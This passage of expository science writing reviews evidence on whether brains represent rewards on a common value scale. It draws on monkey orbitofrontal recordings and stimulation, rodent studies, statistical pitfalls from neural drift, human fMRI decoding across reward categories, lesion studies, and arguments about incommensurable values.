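- *Chosen value cells* follow the value of whichever juice the monkey picks.
- *Chosen juice cells* respond one way when the monkey picks A and another way when it picks B, whatever the amounts.

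These variables explained the neurons' activity better than many others, including the total of the two values and the difference between them. The activity also didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so the neurons weren't simply preparing an eye movement.

With an exchange rate of two, the variables take these values, measured in drops of B:

| Offer | Monkey picks | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value |
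|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | A | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The chosen value cells are the clearest evidence of a shared scale. They respond equally to four drops of B and two drops of A, whereas a neuron that tracked the number of drops would respond more to the four drops of B. However, chosen value depends on which option the monkey picks, so it can't by itself explain the choice.

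Offer value cells could supply the scores that the brain compares, but each one tracks the value of only one juice. Within a session, the value of A is the amount of A times a constant, so a neuron that responded to the number of squares in A's color would look the same as one that tracked A's value.

Satiety, a form of the revaluation test, can separate the two. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) gave monkeys choices between pairs of rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, some rewards lost value faster than others, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed in line with the monkeys' choices. A neuron that responded only to the number of squares would not have changed its response.

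Juices are also similar to each other, so a scale for juices might not cover anything else. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment by Watson and Platt in which male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females. The activity of orbitofrontal neurons tracked the values implied by that trade. In other recordings, neurons combined the amount of juice with its delay or with the effort of getting it.

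### Changing the menu

In the 2008 experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered three juices in pairs and varied the pair from trial to trial. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the result with a restaurant menu, where the neurons respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. This menu invariance in single neurons counts against a pure comparator, in which the signal for steak would depend on the other dish.

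Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that menu invariance also guarantees transitive choices, provided the choices follow the values. If a monkey chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the value of at least one option would have to change depending on what it was offered with.

An earlier experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999) seems to contradict this result. As Hayden and Niv describe it, orbitofrontal neurons responded to the same option weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that the neurons represent relative preference, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it.

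Padoa-Schioppa and Cai instead attribute the finding to *range adaptation*, in which neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. In the 2008 experiment, the pairs changed on every trial, so the neurons had no time to adapt to each pair. Neurons that encode relative preference should still respond differently when the alternative changes, so the 2008 result favors range adaptation. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that result but say that most studies have found responses that depend on the alternatives.

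Range adaptation makes it harder to say that offer value cells share a scale. Suppose the cells for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times per second, and in one session the value of juice A ranges from 0 to 10 and the value of juice B from 0 to 4. Ten spikes per second then stands for a value of 5 in the A cells but only 2 in the B cells. If the brain chose the juice whose cells fired faster, it would choose B at a value of 3 (15 spikes per second) over A at a value of 5 (10 spikes per second).

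Monkeys don't make this mistake. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values doesn't change preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. The offer value cells therefore resemble the hypothetical network that scores each type in its own units and only later converts the scores to a shared scale.

Neurons can also switch from one juice to another. Shi describes a 2016 experiment by Xie and Padoa-Schioppa in which monkeys chose between juices A and B in one block of trials and between C and D in the next. Neurons that had represented A in the first block represented C in the second, while offer value cells remained offer value cells. This helps with a problem raised in *A neuronal theory of sequential economic choice*, which is that the brain would need many duplicate populations of value neurons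 if every option had its own. But it also means that a decoder trained on A and B has to be tested on new juices before anyone can say it reads a general scale.

### Stimulating the value cells

Shi notes that when a monkey is nearly indifferent between its options, random variation in the activity of its offer value cells predicts its choice slightly better than chance. However, a third factor could influence both the cells' activity and the choice.

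Researchers can test whether the cells affect the choice by stimulating them with electric current. But neurons for different juices are mixed together in the orbitofrontal cortex, so an electrode can't stimulate only the cells for juice A. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, used range adaptation to get around this.

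In the example with ranges of 10 and 4, suppose a weak current adds two spikes per second to the firing rate of every offer value cell. That is a tenth of the cells' firing range, so the current adds 1 to the value of A and 0.4 to the value of B. A monkey that was indifferent between the two should now choose A more often. In general, the current should favor the juice with the wider range of values. If the brain compared firing rates directly, the two increases would cancel out.

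Ballesta and colleagues applied a current of 50 microamperes for one second on about half the trials, while both offers were on the screen. Across sessions, the shift in choices correlated with the difference between the ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so that difference accounts for about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shifts. The team sometimes ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts, which helped rule out both as explanations for the shifts. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the chosen juice is worth more.

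The prediction was specific and would have been hard to make without the idea of offer value cells, so the result is good evidence that these cells influence choice. It also supports the claim that the brain converts their activity into common units. The current must have reached chosen juice and chosen value cells too, but Ballesta and colleagues argue that these can't explain the effect, because chosen juice cells don't adapt to the range and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice has it.

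A second experiment used currents of at least 100 microamperes and showed the two offers one after the other. Current during either offer made monkeys favor the other one. The stronger current seems to disrupt the valuation of whichever offer is on the screen. Current during the second offer, when the monkey can compare the two, also made choices more erratic. A follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without altering the offer values.

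Results in rodents are less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and found no effect on their choices. They had earlier found the same for another part. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, did the same in mice, and the exchange rates between juices changed erratically. They found the same three groups of cells as in monkeys, except that those in mice encoded offers by position. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats' economic decisions depended on activity in both the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions.

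The differences may arise because not every choice requires converting between types of reward. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, say that lesion studies in rats suggest the orbitofrontal cortex plays a role only when flavor or identity matters. An animal might need the region to choose between apples and oranges, but not between one apple and three.

### Slow drift and false value neurons

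Many other experiments have looked for action values in the striatum. An animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, whose chances of reward stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. Researchers estimate the value Q of each action from the animal's history. After the animal takes an action and receives reward R,

new Q = old Q + α(R − old Q)

If α is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises a value of 0.5 only to 0.55, so the estimates change slowly. The researchers then look for neurons whose firing follows one of the two values but not the other.

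Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) showed in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that this method can find value neurons where there are none. A neuron's firing may drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the task, and two slowly changing quantities often rise and fall together by coincidence. The usual statistical test treats every trial as independent evidence, so it counts a single coincidence many times.

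They simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and compared them with action values from unrelated sessions. The standard test classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, about four times as many as expected by chance. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did follow an action value, so in these simulations a positive result was almost no evidence that a neuron followed one. When they compared unrelated action values with recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anesthetized rats, the false positive rates were 36% and 23%. Adding more trials doesn't solve the problem.

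Under a stricter test, a neuron counts as a value neuron only if its activity tracks the values from its own session better than values from other sessions. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to earlier recordings from rats, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. In simulations, the stricter test also detected fewer of the true value neurons (29% instead of 42%), but that loss seems too small to explain the whole drop.

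They also object that a neuron may represent the policy and still look like an action-value neuron. They simulated an agent that adjusted its probability of choosing each action without ever computing a value. Of the neurons that represented this probability, 38% were misclassified as action-value neurons. The probability correlates with both estimated values, but in noisy data only one of the correlations may reach statistical significance.

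In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalyzing their own recordings with several tests that allow for drift. On simulated drifting neurons, these tests gave only the expected number of false positives. On the real data, most of the tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat brain region studied except one part of the striatum. The test that compares sessions found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several regions, including the striatum. Shin and colleagues think this test may be too strict for their data, because the blocks followed similar schedules in different sessions, so action values were often similar across sessions.

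The reply to the drift objection is stronger than the reply about policy. Shin and colleagues used the sum of the two action values as a stand-in for state value and the difference between them as a stand-in for policy. Many of their action-value neurons also followed the sum, which a pure policy neuron would not do. But a neuron that combined a state value with a preference for the left action could look exactly like a neuron for the left action's value:

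(Q_L + Q_R) + (Q_L − Q_R) = 2Q_L

Shin and colleagues found that populations of neurons in many regions carry a mixture of these signals, so this possibility remains open.

The drift objection matters much less for the juice experiments because the amounts on offer vary unpredictably from trial to trial, and a neuron whose activity drifts slowly is unlikely to track them. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend a similar design and limit their criticism to action values in the striatum. Drift can cause the same problem in a game-playing network, because both its activations and its chance of winning may change gradually during a game.

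### Can a brain choose without values?

Hayden and Niv accept that neural activity correlates with value but doubt that brains normally choose by computing value. They define value as a single number for an option's worth, comparable across all goods and independent of the alternatives. A brain could instead learn a policy directly, like the agent in their example with one, two or three drops of juice. One such design is the actor–critic system, in which a critic learns state values and an actor uses them to adjust its tendencies to act.

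They also give other explanations for the recordings. In many experiments the monkey sees only a few options, and neurons might represent which option is present rather than how good it is. Some of these neurons would still seem to follow value by chance. If a neuron responds to three options with random strengths, its responses will line up with value, either rising or falling, in two of the six possible orders. This explanation works poorly for the juice experiments because they use many amounts, and with seven amounts the chance of lining up is only 2 in 5,040.

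Hayden and Niv propose a harder test. If neurons represent value, a new combination of two stimuli that each promise 0.1 milliliters of juice should produce the same response as one stimulus that promises 0.2. They knew of no experiment that had tested this. The closest result comes from an earlier study by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues (2019), in which monkeys chose between bundles of two juices. Some orbitofrontal neurons tracked the combined value of a bundle and responded alike to different bundles that the monkey liked equally. This is strong evidence that these neurons represent the value of both juices in the same units, but it doesn't show whether the values of separately learned stimuli add up.

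Showing options one at a time helps test for a comparator. Hayden and Niv note that neural activity correlates with the value of the first option when it appears, and with the difference in value between the two options when the second appears. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, also found many neurons that encode this difference after the second option appears. A pure comparator could explain the second response but not the first. Hayden and Niv reply that the first response also reflects how likely the monkey is to choose that option. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found separate directions for value and choice in the combined activity of many neurons, which suggests that the value signal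 is more than an early sign of the choice.

A deeper objection is that researchers infer value from choices, so they have no independent measure to check the neurons against. To distinguish value from preference, Hayden and Niv want cases where the preference changes but the value neurons don't. Recordings from monkeys that saw offers in sequence come close to this. The monkeys favored their preferred juice more than when both offers appeared together, which changed the exchange rate between the juices. Shi found no matching change in the offer value cells and traced the bias to a late stage of the trial, after the comparison, which suggests that these cells don't simply reflect the monkey's choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports the same line of work.

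Whether the scores should be called "value" matters less for a shared scale, because preference scores would also form one if they were comparable across options of every type. Hayden and Niv's evidence that responses depend on the alternatives is the more serious challenge, because a score that changes with the other options available can't be reused in every comparison.

It is also unclear where the scores come from. In 2024, *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* tested one possible source, a brain region that processes taste. The neurons the study found encoded the flavor, amount and value of the juice the monkey chose, rather than those of each offer separately.

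Hayden and Niv accept that brains can compute values when a choice requires it. Monkeys in these experiments train for a long time on choices between amounts of juice, so the training may have taught them to use a common scale. Researchers could test this by training monkeys separately on two kinds of reward, such as juice and pictures, and recording from their neurons the first time the monkeys choose between the two.

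## Common value signals in the human brain

Most evidence about value in the human brain comes from functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into *voxels*, cubes a few millimeters wide. The method averages over tens of thousands of neurons at a time, as Rolls (2021) notes in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, so researchers have had to work out whether one signal covers every kind of reward or several signals sit close together. Many have studied the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that includes the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

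### Why overlap is not enough

In 2009, Chib and colleagues had people bid for snacks, money and small consumer goods. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the bids for all three. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on food choice, describes a later meta-analysis in which several regions responded to the value of rewards, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did so for each type of reward taken separately.

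Some overlap in brain activity has little to do with value. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that looking at snacks, consumer goods, daily activities and environmental proposals activated the same areas, and that the pattern resembled a network involved in attention. The overlap may reflect people concentrating on the task.

Even if activity in a region rises with the value of both food and money, separate neurons may be responsible. Suppose each euro of food value raises activity by 2 in one voxel and by 1 in its neighbor, while each euro of money raises it by 1 in the first and by 2 in the second. The average rises by 1.5 in both cases, so the region seems to have a common signal. But if we subtract the average from each voxel, food raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5, and money does the reverse. A decoder trained to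 read food value from what is left would rank amounts of money in reverse order.

### Training on one category and testing on another

In a 2013 study, researchers in Dublin ran a test of this kind on 13 people. In the scanner, each person bid between €0 and €4 for an 80% chance of receiving an item. The 120 items were split equally among snacks, sums of money and consumer goods such as books and DVDs. For a few of the bids, the researchers then drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the chance at that price rather than at their bid, so it was best to bid what the chance was worth to them. Someone who valued it at €3 would miss out at a price of €2 if they bid only €1, and might have to pay €4 if they bid €4.

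The researchers split each category into high-value and low-value items at each person's median bid. They then subtracted the smooth value signal that earlier studies had found, leaving finer patterns in small groups of voxels. They trained decoders on these patterns to tell high-value from low-value items in one category, and tested them on another. In one area of the medial prefrontal cortex, the decoders performed better than chance in all six train-test combinations of the three categories.

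On the underside of the frontal lobes, the researchers found patterns that predicted value for only one category of goods. An area toward the back predicted the value of food, and one farther forward predicted the value of consumer goods. Data from the earlier bidding experiment showed the same arrangement. The researchers suggest that the brain first works out value from a good's particular qualities. The salt in peanuts, for example, makes them worth more to someone who lacks salt than to someone who is thirsty. They suggest that the brain then passes this value on in a general form.

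The study found no separate code for the value of money. One possible explanation it offers is that money can be exchanged for anything and has no taste or smell of its own. A more mundane possibility is that the screen displayed the sums of money, so participants didn't have to work out what they were worth.

Brain activity from hand movements could have looked like a general value signal, because people pressed a button for every bid except zero. When the researchers excluded the zero bids, the signal remained, but only at a more lenient statistical threshold. The earlier experiment is less open to this objection, because people responded on every trial and the decoders still transferred.

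The experiment provides less evidence about whether the brain uses the same units for each category. A decoder trained on food could still tell high-value books from low-value ones if the brain represented each euro of a book's value half as strongly, as with the probe that halved the values of one option type. But a brain that compared these signals directly would then pick a €3 snack over a €4 book. The transfer shows that value changes the pattern in a similar direction for each category, which is necessary but not sufficient for a shared scale.

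Gross, Woelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories*, used options that have less in common. People imagined the pleasure they would get from snacks and from activities such as playing sports, going out for drinks or daydreaming. Decoders trained on the prefrontal patterns for either category reliably predicted preferences in the other.

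Gross and colleagues could also predict preferences across participants, which is good evidence that value has a similar pattern in different brains. They conclude that the scale is comparable even between people, but the prediction doesn't require equal signals to mean equal value. Suppose one person's signal runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 5. A decoder could find the better-liked options in both, although a signal of 5 would indicate a middling option for the first person and the best possible option for the second.

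### Lotteries seen and heard

In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) kept the type of reward the same and changed the sense through which people learned about it. In each trial, 26 people chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery, such as a 30% chance of 35 shekels. They either read the amount and the probability on a screen or heard them through headphones. Shuster and Levy fitted the value of a lottery with the formula

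value = probability × amount^α

where an α below 1 means that a person dislikes risk. The average α was 0.61 for lotteries people saw and 0.62 for those they heard, and the two correlated at 0.97 across people. At 0.62, the 30% chance of 35 shekels has a value of 2.7 and the sure 10 shekels a value of 4.2, so a typical participant would turn the lottery down even though it pays slightly more on average.

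Researchers trained a decoder to distinguish high-value from low-value lotteries in one format, then tested it on lotteries in the other. Its accuracy averaged 59% across the voxels of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that passed a significance test, compared with 50% for guessing. Including only those voxels probably inflated the average.

Auditory cortex tracked value only for lotteries people heard, and higher visual areas only for those they saw. As in the Dublin study, the brain had a general value signal alongside more specific ones.

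Shuster and Levy also searched the rest of the brain and found seven more regions where decoders transferred, including the amygdala, the thalamus and the cerebellum. Accuracy was 59% in nearly all of them, so the result is not specific to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These regions may share a signal broader than value, such as excitement about a large prize. Because the same 13 lotteries appeared in both formats, a decoder could also have succeeded by detecting large sums of money. We could check this by testing the decoder on lotteries with the same prize but different chances of winning, such as 50 shekels at 35% and at 62%.

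### Separating value from salience

A signal that grows with the size of a prize may reflect *salience* rather than value. Salience is how important something is and how much attention it attracts, whether it is good or bad. The two are hard to tell apart using rewards alone, because the best rewards are also the most important ones. Punishments make it possible to separate them, since a severe electric shock has very low value but high salience.

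Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation*, raised this objection to the earlier transfer experiments, which had used only rewards. They scanned 18 people while showing them shapes that each predicted one of four outcomes: winning money, losing money, seeing an attractive face, or receiving a shock to the ankle. Each outcome came in four strengths, with wins ranging from $1 to $100, and people received the predicted outcome one time in three.

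People rated how pleasant each shape was from 1 to 9. The researchers used the rating as the measure of value and its squared distance from the neutral point as the measure of salience:

salience = (rating − 5)²

A shape rated 9 and a shape rated 1 therefore have the same salience, 16, and a neutral shape has none. If people had seen only shapes rated 5 or higher, value and salience would always have risen together.

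Average activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value and showed no significant effect of salience. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region that also appears in many studies of reward, followed both. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded to salience, with high activity for very good and very bad outcomes and low activity for neutral ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that this U-shaped pattern could also come from two groups of neurons in the same voxels, one responding to rewards and the other to punishments.

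They also separated the activity of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex into independent components. The largest component, which was close to the region's average activity, tracked value but not category. A smaller one tracked both. The region thus seems to represent both how good an outcome is and what kind of outcome it is.

This makes salience an unlikely explanation for the value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but the evidence for a common code is weaker here than in the transfer experiments. Average activity can rise for two kinds of reward even if separate neurons respond to each. Also, when Zhang and colleagues searched the brain for fine-grained patterns of value, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not stand out. A decoder trained on winning money and tested on shocks would combine the strengths of both designs. It should rank the strongest shock lowest if it reads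 value and highest if it reads salience.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Brain scans can show that a value signal exists, but not that people need it to choose. Studies of patients with brain damage can test this, much as ablation does in a network. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, describes early links between this damage and apathy, poor judgment, indecisiveness and bad economic decisions. Those problems have many possible causes, but Fellows and Farah (2007) and Camille and colleagues (2011) found a more specific one, which was that their patients made less consistent choices.

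Inconsistency is what we would expect if the damage made the scores on a shared scale noisier. In the earlier Thurstonian example with three options, asking once about each pair produced a cycle 15.5% of the time. If the noise in every score doubles while the means stay the same, the chances of choosing the better option fall from 73%, 66% and 84% to 62%, 58% and 69%. The chance of a cycle then rises to

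0.62 × 0.58 × 0.31 + 0.38 × 0.42 × 0.69 ≈ 0.22

which is close to the 25% expected from random choice. The person would still have the same preferences on average.

Patients' inconsistent choices after damage to this region suggest that something in it normally keeps choices in line with each other. The damage would not necessarily have this effect if the region were irrelevant or easy to replace. Even someone who lost all sense of value could choose very consistently by always taking the larger item, or the sweeter one. Researchers did not find a similar dependence in Gemma, whose choices hardly changed when they removed the direction that predicted its preferences across topics. The comparison is rough because an injury destroys far more than one direction.

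The damaged part might also compare scores instead of producing them. Rolls thinks that the orbitofrontal cortex represents value on a continuous scale and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps to choose between values. Damage to either step could make choices erratic. To tell which step is damaged, researchers could have patients rate options one at a time on several occasions. The ratings should vary more than those of healthy people if the scores have become noisy, but not if only the comparison is impaired.

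Inconsistent choices alone also don't show that the lost scale covered every category. If damage affected only a general scale, patients might still choose well between two snacks but not between a snack and a book. The researchers in Dublin predicted that a small injury to one of the category-specific areas would instead disturb choices about one class of goods and spare the rest. They doubt that injuries in human patients are ever precise enough to test this, and suggest using animals.

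### A common scale that keeps rewards distinct

Rolls holds that the brain puts rewards on a common scale but does not convert them into a common currency, by which he means a signal of general reward that no longer identifies the specific reward. An animal that knew only that something worth 7 was available would not know whether to drink, chew or move toward the fire. The brain therefore has to represent what each reward is as well as its value.

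Research on satiety supports the claim that identity matters. When people drank either tomato juice or chocolate milk until they wanted no more, the response of their orbitofrontal cortex to that drink fell to zero, but the response to the other drink did not. Rolls first came across the effect while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus. The neuron had stopped responding to a sweet taste after the monkey had drunk its fill, but it responded strongly when Rolls pulled a peanut out of a pocket.

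Rolls supports the common scale with an imaging experiment in which a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity in the same range. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the equal ranges could come from range adaptation, which lets offer value cells in monkeys fire equally fast for juices of very different value. A better test would check whether people are indifferent between a taste and a warmth that produce equal activity.

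Most supporters of a common currency could accept nearly all of this position. *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex*, by Grabenhorst and Rolls, describes a system that values different stimuli on one scale and a separate network that turns those values into a choice. The Dublin researchers likewise say that the brain has to tie the result of a comparison to a specific good, and both they and Zhang and colleagues found category information in or near the value areas. Prices work the same way, since any two can be compared even though each is attached to a particular item. The disagreement is mostly about the word "currency", because a shared scale as defined here requires only that the scores be comparable.

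### Options that may share no scale

Walasek and Brown argue instead that people have no higher scale for weighing standards such as research and teaching against each other, as when comparing two job candidates. They call these standards *covering values*. When several matter at once, in their view, people have to choose by one of them or count how many each option wins on.

Counting wins can produce cycles. Walasek and Brown give the example of three apartments, ranked here from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

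| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who chooses the apartment that is better on more attributes will therefore prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Walasek and Brown think this way of choosing helps explain why experiments so often find inconsistent preferences. They also point out that the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have been given, which would be odd if pain and money had a fixed exchange rate.

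Neither observation rules out a shared scale. Choices made on a shared scale can still form cycles if they are noisy or if the context changes how much each attribute counts. People may also value an extra euro less when they have more euros, in which case they would pay more for the same relief even on a shared scale.

Walasek and Brown have two replies to the imaging evidence. First, they argue that a brain can appear to compute value when it doesn't. They cite a heuristic that chooses using only the attribute on which the options vary most. Suppose one job scores 9 for pay and 5 for its commute, and another scores 4 and 6. The jobs differ more in pay, so the heuristic picks the first job. Adding up the scores gives the same choice, 14 against 10. With two options and two equally weighted attributes, the heuristic and the sum always agree, because the larger difference decides which total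 is higher.

Critics in neuroeconomics answered that this heuristic fails when options have no attributes in common, and that people and animals face such choices all the time. Walasek and Brown take this as a sign of how much trouble incommensurable goods cause for economic models. The heuristic also has a problem as an alternative to a shared scale, because we can only tell that the jobs differ more in pay than in commute if we measure both differences in the same units. Otherwise, if we wrote pay in cents instead of euros, it would differ more than commute in almost every choice.

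Their second reply is stronger. A brain signal may reflect how well an option satisfies whichever covering value matters at the moment, which would not make it a universal scale. The transfer experiments leave this possibility open because participants judged every item in the same terms. In Dublin the question was always what people would pay, and Gross and colleagues always had people imagine pleasure. Each experiment thus supplied a covering value for snacks, books and sports alike. The decoders show that the brain can put very different things on one scale when a task requires it, but not that it has a scale for weighing pleasure against, say, loyalty.

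Walasek and Brown argue that an easy choice doesn't prove that a person can weigh the options against each other. They discuss an example from Baron, in which a pregnant woman needs treatment for a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment raises the risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which suggests that she can weigh one risk against the other. But she could reach the same answer with a simple rule, such as ignoring any risk that small.

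An experimenter could test the two explanations by asking people about hypothetical cases that vary both the risk of miscarriage and the danger of the infection. If people use a fixed cutoff, they would start to refuse the treatment at the same risk of miscarriage however dangerous the infection was. If they weigh the two risks on one scale, they should accept a higher risk of miscarriage for a deadlier infection. The experimenter could then repeat the test with pairs of goods that people find much harder to compare.
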